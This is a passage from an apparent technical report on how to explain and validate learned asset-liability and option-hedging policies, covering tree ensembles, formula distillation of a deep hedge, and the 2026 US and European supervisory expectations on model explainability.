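In the swaption experiment, the value of the hedging portfolio ranked high for two of the three loss functions. That value depends partly on the network's own earlier trades, and an ALM policy has many inputs like it. Suppose the policy buys bonds in month 30 because the bank has a lot of cash, and the bank has the cash because the policy borrowed heavily when rates dipped in month 24. A Shapley calculation for month 30 attributes the purchase to the cash without tracing it back to the dip. To find the original cause, the tester has to rerun the path without the dip.

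Explaining a decision also differs from explaining its result. Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right, but both roads are equally long. Attribution can credit the turn entirely to the sign's direction, even though that direction has no effect on the length of the journey. In ALM, the choice between a ten-year and an eleven-year bond may be similar.

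To explain a policy's results, the tester can hide one input for a single month, let the policy act normally afterwards, and record the change in the final loss. Early work did not do this. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents* (2023) describes Shapley values for two learned hedging policies but treats each policy like an ordinary prediction model, so its scores explain the positions rather than their results.

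### Replacing the network with decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the share price is above 1.02. Each series of answers ends in a leaf, which contains a number. One small tree is easy to read but usually too crude to hedge well, so programs add up the outputs of many trees, each fitted to reduce the error left by the previous ones.

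Aaslund, Berge and colleagues (2026), in *X Hedging*, built a hedging policy from such ensembles. It hedges an option over 30 trading days, with a separate ensemble for each date and the share price as the only input. Gradient descent cannot train trees, because a question such as "above 1.02?" has no weight to adjust gradually. The program instead calculates how the final loss would respond to a small change in one day's position, then fits new trees for that day and keeps the other days fixed. It first works backwards from the last date, then goes through the dates in random order 15 times.

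They trained the trees and a standard deep-hedging network on 200,000 simulated paths and tested them on another 100,000. The table shows the standard deviation of the final result in thousandths of the starting share price. Trading costs, where they apply, are 0.1% of the amount traded. The "worse half" loss function averages the squared results over the worse half of outcomes.

| Test | Textbook hedge | Network | Trees |
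|---|---|---|---|
| Call option, no costs, squared error | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Call option, costs, squared error | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Call option, costs, worse half | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Put option, costs, worse half | 4.2 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

The trees did about as well as the network on calls and better on the put, and they took about 30% less time to train on average. Neither beat the textbook hedge on this measure, which is unsurprising because the share price was simulated with the model behind that hedge. The test shows that trees can learn a hedge that is already known.

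With only 20,000 training paths, the network's positions moved well away from the textbook ones, while the trees' positions stayed close. As with adversarial training, the trees' advantage matters less when a bank can simulate its own data. In a market with sudden price jumps, the trees reduced the average of the worst 0.5% of losses from 20.8% to 18.2% of the share price, but raised the loss exceeded in 2.5% of cases from 2.1% to 3.6%.

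The evidence that the trees are easier to explain is indirect. Aaslund and colleagues accept that an ensemble is not fully explainable in the strictest sense. They rely on an earlier user study in which people understood ensembles almost as well as single trees, and they did not test whether traders could predict the model's positions. Their settings allow up to 85 trees, each with up to 25 leaves, for each date in the last round of training. Over 29 dates, that round alone could produce nearly 2,500 trees and more than 61,000 leaves.

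They illustrate the method with one tree from a smaller version, in which a share price of 1.03 leads to a leaf with the value 0.06. A reader can easily follow that path, but no single path explains the actual position, which is a weighted sum over all the trees for that date.

Their policy is easy to understand, but for a different reason. The share price is its only input, so one chart per date shows every decision it can make. The same chart works equally well for the neural network, and they plot both. Neither policy could be charted this way if it had dozens of inputs.

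One practical advantage of trees is that the program can count how many training examples ended in each leaf, which ranged from 21 to 1,952 in the smaller version. A trader can be wary of decisions from leaves with few examples, a warning that isn't available with a network. A drawback for hedging is that the position jumps whenever the share price crosses a threshold. The researchers smoothed the curves in the charts for display, but the policy used for trading still has the jumps.

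### Fitting a simple rule to a trained network

Distillation keeps the network as a teacher. The program records what the network does in many states and looks for a rule that gives similar decisions and is short enough to read. If $\pi$ is the network and $f$ the simpler rule, it looks for the $f$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\pi(x)-f(x)|\,\big]+c\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

where $c$ sets how much accuracy the user will give up for a shorter rule.

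The learned rule can be expressed in several forms, including a decision tree and a linear rule. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a method that turns a network into a tree, then removes branches step by step and measures the reward after each step, so the user can see how each simplification affects the reward. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) reports a linear rule distilled from a trading policy that can buy, sell short or stay out of the market. The linear rule kept most of the information in the original policy and still made a profit.

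The most thorough test of distillation in hedging is *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* by Kirill Zernikov, published in May 2026. It describes how a learned hedge behaves, explains the economic reason for that behaviour, distils the hedge into a formula, and examines the years in which both the hedge and the formula failed.

### What the network learned about index options

A call option on the S&P 500 index of US shares gains value when the index rises above a fixed strike price. If the option gains 0.50 when the index rises by 1, its delta is 0.50, and the delta hedge is to sell half a unit of the index short, which earns money when the index falls. The Black-Scholes formula calculates delta on the assumption that volatility, the typical size of market movements, stays constant. Traders use the implied volatility, the value at which the formula gives the option's market price.

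Zernikov trained networks on real option prices. Each day, each network receives the index level relative to the strike, the time left, the implied volatility and its current position, and chooses the size of the short position for the next day. It never receives the Black-Scholes delta. A hedge lasts 21 trading days, with no trading costs. The reward penalises every daily loss in proportion to its size and gives nothing extra for a gain.

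For each test year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained versions of the network on data ending two years earlier, chose between them using data from the year just before the test, and used the chosen network to hedge options in the test year. Zernikov compared it with a Black-Scholes hedge recalculated daily on the same options.

In every year, the network sold less of the index on average than Black-Scholes did. The table gives this gap in delta, the difference in total reward, and the changes in two measures of risk. Downside variance counts only bad final results, while ordinary variance also counts unusually good ones. An asterisk marks a difference from Black-Scholes that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

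| Year | Average gap in delta | Reward | Downside variance | Ordinary variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −0.036 | +1.95* | −55%* | −16% |
| 2016 | −0.035 | +1.30* | −35%* | −3% |
| 2017 | −0.009 | +0.41* | −15%* | +21% |
| 2018 | −0.026 | +0.52 | −37% | +1% |
| 2019 | −0.027 | +1.21* | −43%* | −17% |
| 2020 | −0.052 | −0.50 | −49%* | −1% |
| 2021 | −0.033 | +1.67* | −36%* | +15% |
| 2022 | −0.045 | −1.91* | −6% | −11% |
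| 2023 | −0.019 | +0.10 | −15%* | +69%* |

The smaller hedge has a plausible economic reason. When the index falls, implied volatility usually rises, which makes the option more valuable and replaces part of the loss. If $\Delta$ is the Black-Scholes delta, $\nu$ the option's gain per point of volatility, $S$ the index and $\sigma$ the implied volatility, the hedge with the lowest variance is

$$h=\Delta+\nu\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(d\sigma,dS)}{\mathrm{Var}(dS)}$$

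Suppose the option has a delta of 0.50 and gains 0.10 for each point that volatility rises, and volatility tends to rise by 0.3 points when the index falls by 1. The option then loses about 0.47 instead of 0.50 for that fall, so the best hedge is 0.47. The gap of −0.03 is close to the average that the network learned.

The smaller hedge moves risk from some days to others. The full Black-Scholes hedge incurred 42% of its daily losses on days when the index and the option rose and volatility fell, because its short position lost more than the option gained. The largest share of the network's losses, 41%, came from days when the index, the option and volatility all fell, so nothing offset the smaller hedge.

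### Two years in which the hedge failed

In 2022 the index fell by 19.9%, and on 55% of the test days the index and the option fell together. On those days the network's short position recovered only 92% of the option's average loss, while the Black-Scholes position recovered 101%. Higher volatility should have covered the rest, but on days when the index fell, rises in volatility offset only 7.9% of the loss from the index. The network's reward per option on these days was 5.47 units lower than that of Black-Scholes. On other days it was 3.56 units higher, which left the network 1.91 units behind overall.

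The failure in 2023 was different and less harmful. Implied volatility was almost uncorrelated with the index that year (−0.08), and movements in the index alone explained 86% of the changes in option prices. These conditions are close to what the Black-Scholes formula assumes, so its hedge worked almost perfectly, reducing variance from 5.713 for the unhedged option to 0.049. The network still sold too little of the index, and its variance was 69% higher than the formula's, at about 0.083. Much of the increase came from unusually good results, which is why downside variance fell. A hedger who wants the final result to be as certain as possible would call this a failure, but the network was not trained for that goal.

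### Turning the network into a formula

Zernikov then used symbolic regression, a program that searches through combinations of simple mathematical operations for a formula that fits the data. The formula had to explain only the departure from Black-Scholes:

$$\hat\Delta=\mathrm{clip}\big(\Delta+g(m,\tau,\sigma),\,0,\,1\big)$$

Here $m$ is the forward price of the index divided by the strike, $\tau$ is the time left, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. For each year, the search produced many candidates. Zernikov took the shortest one whose error in the year before the test was within 10% of the best. For 2016 this was

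$$\hat\Delta=\mathrm{clip}\big(\Delta+\sigma(e^{m}-2.949),\,0,\,1\big)$$

For an option with its strike at the forward price ($m=1$), an implied volatility of 20% and a Black-Scholes delta of 0.52, the correction is $0.20\times(2.718-2.949)=-0.046$, so the hedge is to sell 0.474 units of the index instead of 0.52. If implied volatility is 40%, the correction doubles to −0.092. The correction changes sign at $m\approx1.08$, so when the index is well above the strike, the formula gives a slightly larger hedge than Black-Scholes.

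A readable formula also lets a trader find doubtful cases quickly. For example, an option with about six weeks left, $m=0.9$ and a volatility of 20% has a Black-Scholes delta of about 0.07, but the correction is about −0.10, so the formula gives no hedge. The trader can then check whether the network also gives no hedge or whether the formula fits the network badly there.

On average over the nine years, the formulas differed from the network by 0.021 in delta and had a correlation of 0.995 with it. The high correlation is weak evidence that the formulas explain the network's behaviour, because each formula starts with the Black-Scholes delta, which the network already follows closely. Almost any small correction to that delta would also give a high correlation. The average error of 0.021 is large compared with the behaviour the formulas are meant to explain, since the network's average gap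 from Black-Scholes was only about 0.03. The 95th percentile of the error ranged from 0.031 to 0.079 across the years.

The formulas nevertheless traded well. The table gives averages over the nine test years, all compared with Black-Scholes.

| Measure | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | +0.53 | +1.13 |
| Downside variance | −34% | −40% |
| Ordinary variance | +4% | +1% |
| Years with significantly smaller losses in the worst 5% of cases | 1 | 6 |

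The formulas kept the network's gains and often added to them, probably because a short formula leaves out some of the network's noise. Smoothing the network's decisions without finding a formula also raised the average reward, from 0.53 to 0.67. But the formulas repeated both of the network's failures. They lost 2.38 units of reward in 2022, compared with the network's 1.91, and had a significantly higher variance than Black-Scholes in 2023. Fitting separate formulas for three ranges of $m$ still left a loss of 2.16 in 2022.

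A formula that trades differently from the network is a different policy, so its good results are little evidence that it explains the network well. A bank that runs the network but shows its treasurer the formula is describing a policy it does not use. If the formula performs as well as the network, the bank can avoid this problem by running the formula instead.

### A stronger benchmark, repeated runs and later years

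Since the network mainly corrects for the link between the index and volatility, Black-Scholes may be too weak a rival. Zernikov therefore added a rule in the style of John Hull and Alan White, who had proposed a simple correction in 2017:

$$\Delta_{HW}=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\Delta+\frac{\nu}{S\sqrt{\tau}}\,(a+b\Delta+c\Delta^2),\,0,\,1\Big)$$

The rule's three coefficients come from the year before the test. On average, its downside variance was 28% higher than the network's, and its worst losses were larger. The two were much closer on the reward, which the network had been trained to maximise. The rule's reward was 0.14 lower on average, but significantly better in two years and significantly worse in two.

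That small deficit depends entirely on 2015, when the rule trailed the network by about 6.2. In the other eight years, the rule was ahead by 0.6 on average. Excluding a bad year after seeing the results is not a fair test, and the network still had about 10% lower downside variance in those eight years. But 2015 had only 75 test cases, compared with 759 in 2022, so the evidence that the network earns more reward than a three-coefficient rule is weak. The evidence that the network limits bad final results is stronger. An even simpler rule, which multiplies every Black-Scholes delta by the same number, had higher downside variance than the network in every statistically significant comparison.

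The failures recurred in two further training runs with different random starting weights. The 2022 loss of reward was significant in both, at 3.20 and 1.97, and variance was again higher in 2023. Downside variance was lower than under Black-Scholes in every year of every run, except 2022 in one run.

Zernikov also froze each year's network and ran it on all later years up to 2023. Including the original tests, this gave 45 pairs of network and test year. Downside variance was lower than under Black-Scholes in 36 pairs and never significantly higher. Ordinary variance was lower in only 10 and significantly higher in 17. The pairs overlap a great deal, since 2023 alone appears nine times, but the results suggest that a bank could rely on the protection against bad final results for longer than on the other benefits.

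### Why a readable rule can still fail

The 2016 formula is short enough to memorise, but reading it would not have revealed the problem that arose in 2022. Its inputs describe the option and the current level of volatility. None measures whether volatility still rises when the index falls, although the whole correction depends on that relationship. The network had no such input either, so training built the relationship into the fixed number 2.949. When the relationship weakened, neither the network nor the formula could adjust.

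A reader can find such a weakness by asking which conditions must hold for each constant to stay correct. Here the relevant quantity is the share of the option's loss that rising volatility offsets when the index falls. A trading desk could track this share every week and return to the Black-Scholes hedge when it becomes small. Zernikov did not test such a switch, and the desk would have to choose the threshold without using data from 2022, because the idea for the switch came from that year.

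The same question applies to ALM. A formula distilled from the Swiss policies could include deposits as an input and still not respond usefully to withdrawals, because the networks were never trained on any.

### From one hedge to a whole balance sheet

An ALM policy has no Black-Scholes formula to start from, but the fixed schedule inside the Swiss network can take its place. A treasury could first fit one rule to the network's monthly adjustment of investments and another to its adjustment of borrowing. For borrowing, the rule might be

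$$\hat s_t=\bar s_t+b\,(S_t-\bar S_t)+c\,(k_t-\bar k_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the network's adjustment in month $t$, $S_t$ is the bank's interest rate sensitivity, $k_t$ is the difference between long and short rates, and a bar means the average over all scenarios in that month.

The treasury should measure how much of the network's reaction to events the rule explains:

$$F=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(s_t-\hat s_t)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(s_t-\bar s_t)^2\big]}$$

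A rule with $F=0$ reproduces the network no better than a fixed schedule, and one with $F=1$ copies it exactly. Matching only the part of the strategy that is the same in every scenario does not raise $F$ above zero, so this measure avoids the inflated correlation in the option study.

The two adjustments still leave out the choice of maturities. Formulas for all 29 amounts would be hard to read, so the treasury should instead distil the exposures that the trades create, such as the change in the sensitivity gaps at two, five and ten years. A treasurer can judge three such formulas, and a separate calculation can choose the bonds. The treasury could also build this structure in from the start by making the network choose target exposures, which a fixed calculation would turn into trades. Kim and colleagues similarly force their stock-return model to estimate analysts' opinions first.

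Small errors matter more for the Swiss bank, which cannot sell its bonds, than in Zernikov's tests, where trading was free and the hedge could be corrected the next day. Suppose the bank has a balance sheet of 100 and equity of 10, and each month the simpler rule borrows 0.05 less at the ten-year maturity than the network does, an error that would look negligible in a table. After five years the difference is 3, which makes the bank's equity about 2 percentage points more sensitive to a rise in rates, or about a quarter of the 8.5% limit.

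The treasury has to run the distilled rule in the simulator for the full horizon and compare its equity and breaches with the network's. It should also collect the balance sheets that the rule produces, record what the network would do from each one, and refit the rule. Otherwise the rule may drift into situations that its training examples don't cover.

Replacing the network with trees is less promising for a bank. LightGBM, the program behind X Hedging, produces one number per ensemble, so setting 29 amounts in each of 60 months would require 1,740 ensembles. At 85 trees each, that is almost 148,000 trees, with dozens of inputs instead of one. Trees would be more useful for the small set of target exposures, with time as an input so that one ensemble per exposure can cover every month.

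If the distilled rule scores within the range of repeated training runs of the network, the treasury has little reason to deploy the network. If it scores clearly worse, the scenarios with the largest differences show where the network does something the rule leaves out. A treasurer can search those scenarios month by month for the missing input. Adding it and refitting the rule will either close the gap or narrow down the behaviour that is still unexplained.

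## What supervisors ask for and why a learned rule is hard to explain

A bank must answer to its supervisor even when it cannot explain everything its policy does. The texts relevant to a learned ALM policy cover models, AI or investment in general, and only some are binding. Most allow evidence from tests, but they also expect people inside the institution to understand a model well enough to challenge it.

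### The US guidance on models

The main US text is SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which it issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that Krabichler and Teichmann had described as the standard for thinking about model risk. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

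Its legal force is weak. The agencies write that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. They can still act when poor management of model risk results in violations of law or in unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC revised its enforcement standards in August 2026. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that the changes direct examiners to focus on issues that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or compliance with the law. The OCC may also act against a large or complex bank over practices that would not bring the same response at a community bank.

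Under the guidance, model validation consists of checking that the design is sound, comparing outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring the model in use. The agencies accept that evaluating the theory behind a model's design is not always practical, and suggest "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as alternatives. These alternatives matter for Deep ALM because no theory predicts what a trained network will do. A comparison with fixed schedules or duration matching can therefore count as evidence about the design, although the agencies don't specify how much evidence is enough.

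US regulators used to be more explicit about explanation. In a 2021 handbook, the OCC told banks to determine whether a model was explainable enough for its intended use (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, *Managing explanations*, 2025). It withdrew the handbook when it adopted the new guidance (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

Comparing outputs with real outcomes is harder for a policy than for a forecast. A bank can compare predicted deposit withdrawals with actual ones every month. A policy produces decisions, and the bank never observes what its equity would have been under different ones. It can estimate this by running a benchmark strategy on the yield curves that actually occurred, but the evidence accumulates slowly. In the five-year Swiss tests, the network's lead over the time-varying schedule averaged 0.020 of starting equity, with a standard deviation of about 0.022 if the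 two results have a correlation of 0.8. To have an 80% chance of confirming a lead of that size at the 95% confidence level, the bank would need about

$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times0.022}{0.020}\right)^2\approx 9.5$$

separate five-year periods, or 47 years. Real outcomes can reveal a disaster much sooner than that, but they cannot confirm an ordinary advantage within a treasurer's career. Tests on historical yield curves help, though few countries have many independent five-year periods of usable data.

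The agencies also ask banks to consider risks that several models share. In ALM, for example, a bank may use the same deposit assumption to train its policy and to measure its interest rate risk. An error in that assumption would then distort both the strategy and the risk measurement that should reveal the problem. An independent validator should therefore have a separate deposit model.

### Whether a learned policy is a "model" or an "agent"

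SR 26-2 may not cover a learned policy. The agencies define a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that this definition is narrower than the one from 2011. A policy's output is a decision rather than an estimate. A bank could describe borrowing CHF 120 million at ten years as its estimate of the best amount, but that would be a loose use of the word. However, the agencies say that models that help manage a bank's financial risks are generally among the riskier ones, which suggests that they would want to include policies. The scenario generator, the deposit model and the valuation of the balance sheet all produce estimates, so the guidance covers them whether or not it covers the policy.

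The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but keep other AI models in scope. They do not define "agentic". Krabichler and Teichmann call their network an "artificial financial agent", and reinforcement learning researchers use "agent" for any program that chooses actions. If the agencies meant "agentic" in that sense, the guidance would not cover Deep ALM.

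The agencies probably did not have networks like the Swiss one in mind when they excluded "agentic AI". In the industry, the term usually means a system, often built on a language model, that plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out. The Swiss network receives a fixed list of numbers and returns 29 amounts. It has no tools and cannot choose a different task. The agencies' reason for the exclusion also fits language-model systems much better than a small network of a kind researchers have used for decades.

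Under a later document, the answer depends partly on how the bank uses the network. On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", a term it took from an executive order and uses for AI in general. A footnote leaves non-agentic models under the April guidance. The OCC bases its risk classes on the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and how much authority the bank gives the system, rather than on technical sophistication. It says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. If a rules-based program can be an agent, the authority to act matters more than the technology. A network that recommends trades to a treasurer would then belong under the April guidance, while the same network connected to the trading system could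 fall under the November framework.

A bank would gain little by choosing the label that suits it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new expectations for banks and that the principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for agentic systems too. The factors for classifying a use include explainability and whether the bank can reverse a decision. In the Swiss model, decisions are hard to reverse because the bank has to hold every bond to maturity.

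The agencies may still clarify the scope. In April they planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI models "in the near future", but the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists none up to 2 December 2026. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks have to confront the risks with or without definitive guidance.

The umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of US banks has already published questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that federal regulators are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

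### The European texts

The five relevant European texts come from EU legislation, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the Swiss supervisor FINMA, and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA).

| Text | Legal force | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Prudent person principle in the Solvency II directive | Binding through national law | All investments of EU insurers, however they select them |
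| EIOPA's opinion on AI governance, August 2025 | Not binding; addressed to national supervisors | Insurers' AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk |
| FINMA Guidance 08/2024, December 2024 | Not a binding rule; sets out risks and FINMA's observations | Swiss banks, insurers and other supervised institutions |
| PRA supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024 | Expectations rather than rules | UK banks with permission to use internal models for regulatory capital |
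| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding | AI systems in general, but its high-risk list does not include ALM |

The prudent person principle allows an insurer to invest only in assets whose risks it can properly identify, measure, monitor, manage, control and report. Assets that back insurance obligations must also suit the nature and duration of those obligations. EU law sets a similar principle for occupational pension funds. The principle concerns the risks of the investments, so an insurer can satisfy much of it without explaining its network. For example, it can measure the duration of a bond portfolio regardless of who or what chose the bonds. Managing and controlling the risk is harder if the insurer cannot anticipate what the network will buy next.

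EIOPA goes further in its opinion, asking insurers to give meaningful explanations of their AI systems' outputs. The explanation should suit the recipient, and an insurer that cannot fully explain a system should add other safeguards. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, a global standard setter, published similar guidance in July 2025. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, an insurer could choose simpler models when the risks are high or the tools for explanation are inadequate. When a system is unreliable in unexpected conditions, it should fail safely or hand the decision to a person.

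FINMA's guidance applies to the kind of bank in the Swiss study. *Explainability of an AI system*, a commentary on the Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch, calls explainability one of the guidance's key points. FINMA warned that people cannot critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. It looked more closely at explainability when an institution had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, this closer look involved understanding what drives an application or how it behaves under different conditions, to judge whether its results are plausible and robust. That is close to measuring policy responses and running scenario tests, and it doesn't require reading the network's weights.

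The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so it covers a list of proposed trades more easily than the US definition does. The PRA describes explainability as how well people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. It counts a lack of explainability as one source of complexity, which can put a model in a higher risk class and subject it to stricter checks.

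The AI Act has the least effect on ALM. Its high-risk list has two entries aimed at banks and insurers: judging the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A decision to issue ten-year bonds falls under neither entry, so the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk duties makes no difference to a learned ALM policy. A network that also decided which individuals could borrow could fall under the first entry.

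### What the Financial Stability Institute proposes

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors. The paper represents their own views and has no legal force. They define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a person, and interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand its inner workings. An interpretable model is therefore explainable, but a model can be explainable without being interpretable. They treat explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor's answer may be "yes, to a certain extent". Other bodies define the terms differently, and the US standards institute NIST nearly reverses them. Before answering its supervisor, a bank should therefore check whether the question is about the model's output or its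 inner workings.

They list five limits of current methods for explaining an opaque model. Each could arise in ALM:

| Limit | Possible example in ALM |
|---|---|
| The explanation is inaccurate | The treasurer reads a short formula, while the bank runs a network that trades differently |
| It is unstable | A tiny change in one rate shifts most of the credit for a decision from the yield curve to the cash position |
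| It does not generalise | An account that fits upward-sloping curves fails when the curve inverts |
| Nobody can verify it | Two methods give different reasons for a bond purchase, and there is no agreed way to choose between them |
| It is plausible but misleading | The level of rates seems to explain a purchase whose timing depends on when the simulation stops |

They also point out that existing guidelines require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. A complex model in an important role gets a high risk rating, which brings stricter requirements.

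Their proposals try to loosen this. Supervisors would set different standards of explainability for different uses and ask for several methods of explanation. A developer would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for instance by showing how much better it performs across substantially different scenarios. A supervisor could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of the standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" and the institution adds safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic shutdown. The proposals include tighter restrictions for calculating regulatory capital, such as allowing complex models only for certain types of risk.

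The published Swiss results would probably not justify such an exception. The network barely beat the fixed schedule when rates rose, and it was not compared with a simple rule that reacts to interest rates, so nobody knows how much of its advantage requires a complex model. A bank could run that comparison without understanding the network any better than the researchers did.

### Decisions that depend on the date and the path

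Explaining a learned ALM policy is harder than explaining a model that scores loan applications, because each decision depends on earlier ones and on the date. Suppose a validator describes the bank's state with six numbers: three for the yield curve, and one each for cash, equity and interest rate sensitivity. If each number can be low, medium or high, there are 729 combinations. Over 60 months that makes 43,740 situations, each with 29 amounts, or nearly 1.3 million numbers. Many combinations would never occur, but a list of the rest would still be too long to explain the policy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

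The Swiss network also takes elapsed time as an input, so a treasurer who asks why the bank should buy bonds this month may get the answer that it is month 24 of 60 in the simulation, which is irrelevant to the bank.

Retraining makes a learned rule harder to explain. Each new network starts at month zero, and Krabichler and Teichmann observe that a trained network typically reshuffles the balance sheet from the start, as the five-year Swiss policy did. If every retrained policy begins with a large restructuring, the treasury has to explain a new one each time. The earlier restructuring may have left little to change, but the bank needs to test this by training a second network from a balance sheet that the first one produced. Either way, a validator's explanation of the old network does not automatically apply to the new one.

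### Portfolios that are almost equally good

The question of why a strategy chose a particular trade may have no useful answer, because many other trades would have been just as good. If the bank borrows CHF 100 million for ten years when all rates are 1%, the debt falls in value by about CHF 9.47 million for each percentage point that rates rise. Borrowing CHF 50 million for nine years and CHF 50 million for eleven has the same effect to within CHF 5,000, and the bank pays the same total borrowing spread over the life of the debt.

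The Swiss model leaves a lot of this freedom. Let $d_j$ be a small change in borrowing at maturity $j$, $c_j$ the cost of the spread at that maturity, and $s_{jk}$ the debt's exposure to the $k$-th of the three patterns that move the simulated yield curve. A change in the mix leaves the amount borrowed, the cost and the exposures the same if

$$\sum_j d_j=0,\qquad \sum_j c_jd_j=0,\qquad \sum_j s_{jk}d_j=0\quad\text{for }k=1,2,3$$

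This gives five equations for 16 maturities, so at least 11 independent changes satisfy all of them, provided no amount falls below zero. The resulting portfolios still differ somewhat, because their exposures diverge as the debts age and the liquidity limits treat short debts differently. But the differences in the score can be too small for training to detect, and which portfolio the network learns then depends on chance.

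This affects both explanation and reproducibility. The bank can explain why the strategy chose ten-year debt over two-year debt, because two-year debt would leave the bank much more exposed to rising rates. But there may be no reason it chose ten-year debt over a mix of nine and eleven, and a tool that offers one anyway will mislead. A second training run may also choose the other portfolio. To address FINMA's concern about reproducible results, the bank should distinguish repeating a decision from repeating the training. A stored network gives the same amounts for the same inputs, so the bank can reproduce any past decision if it keeps the weights and the data. It should promise only that retraining will produce similar exposures, not the same trades, and it has to test that.

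### Reasons that arrive after the decision

The network outputs amounts of money but no reasons for them. In the Swiss study, the researchers supplied the reasons afterwards by looking at charts of trades and interest rates. Some of these explanations are convincing, but others, such as the one for the heavy early borrowing, are incomplete.

Developers know the policy's decision before they look for a reason, and they want the policy to make sense, which can influence their explanation. A validator can guard against this by having them write down their account of the policy in advance. The validator then chooses 100 states that the developers have not seen and changes one input in each. A third person uses only the written account to predict whether each change will raise or lower borrowing. Someone guessing at random would get 59 or more right less than 5% of the time, so even 60 correct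 answers would show that the account contains some information. A bank should want far more than that, particularly in the states where a wrong prediction would be expensive. It should also check whether the account does better than always predicting the more common direction.

Validators can also test the cause of a strategy's behaviour by experiment instead of relying on opinion. Krabichler and Teichmann suggest that regulators could find out what a regulatory rule does by switching it on and off in the simulation and observing how the trained agent's behaviour changes. They propose the same method for pricing liquidity. If developers say that a liquidity limit causes a large cash position, for example, a validator can remove the limit, retrain the agent and see whether the position changes.

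### Different explanations for different people

The people who approve or supervise a policy make different decisions, so they need different information about it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences. ALM lacks at least one common audience, the customer, because customers cannot ask why the bank issued a ten-year bond.

| Person | Decision | Useful explanation |
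|---|---|---|
| Board member | Whether to accept the risk | The largest exposures the policy builds up, the conditions in which it loses money, and its assumptions about depositors |
| Treasurer | Whether to carry out this month's trades | How the trades change the sensitivity gaps, which input prompted them, and what a simple rule would have done |
| Validator | Whether the evidence supports the intended use | The loss function, the scenario generator, repeated training runs, and predictions that failed |
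| Supervisor | Whether the bank controls the risk | The validator's findings, the known weaknesses, and who can overrule the policy |

International standards on models for regulatory capital make the board and senior management responsible for understanding the consequences and limitations of a model's outputs, and an ALM committee could reasonably apply the same test. Krabichler and Teichmann suggest identifying "no-action regions", the balance sheets that the trained policy would leave unchanged. These regions would help by showing the board what counts as a good balance sheet under the policy. If those balance sheets have more long-term debt or less cash than the bank's own risk policy allows, the board can discuss the conflict without any knowledge of neural networks.

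The validator needs much more detail than the board, partly because SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by independent experts with enough standing to force changes. The board and the validator can receive different explanations only if both describe the same policy. If a bank tells its board that the policy hedges against rising rates, but gives its validator charts showing an exposure to rising rates in the final years, it needs to resolve the contradiction.

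### May a bank use what it cannot explain?

The case against using an unexplained policy rests on these premises:

1. An institution must control the risks that it takes.
2. A learned ALM policy determines much of its interest rate and liquidity risk.
3. To control that risk, the institution must know how the policy will behave in conditions it has not yet met.
4. Only an understanding of why the policy makes its decisions can provide that knowledge.
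5. Nobody has such an understanding of a large neural network.

It follows that the institution may not use the policy.

The requirement to control risk is hard to dispute, and the prudent person principle makes it law for EU insurers. Whether a learned policy determines the risk depends on how it is used. A treasurer who reviews every proposed trade takes part in the decision, although reviewers can get used to approving whatever the program proposes.

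The argument is strongest in its premise about new conditions. The 1,600 Swiss tests, for example, don't show what the policies would do in a run on deposits. Supervisors have long been wary for this reason. The Basel Committee wrote in 2001 that a credit-rating model gives no confidence if it is a black box that bank staff do not understand well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues likewise think a supervisor is unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand.

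Defenders of Deep ALM can attack the claim that only an understanding of the mechanism will do. They have several good points:

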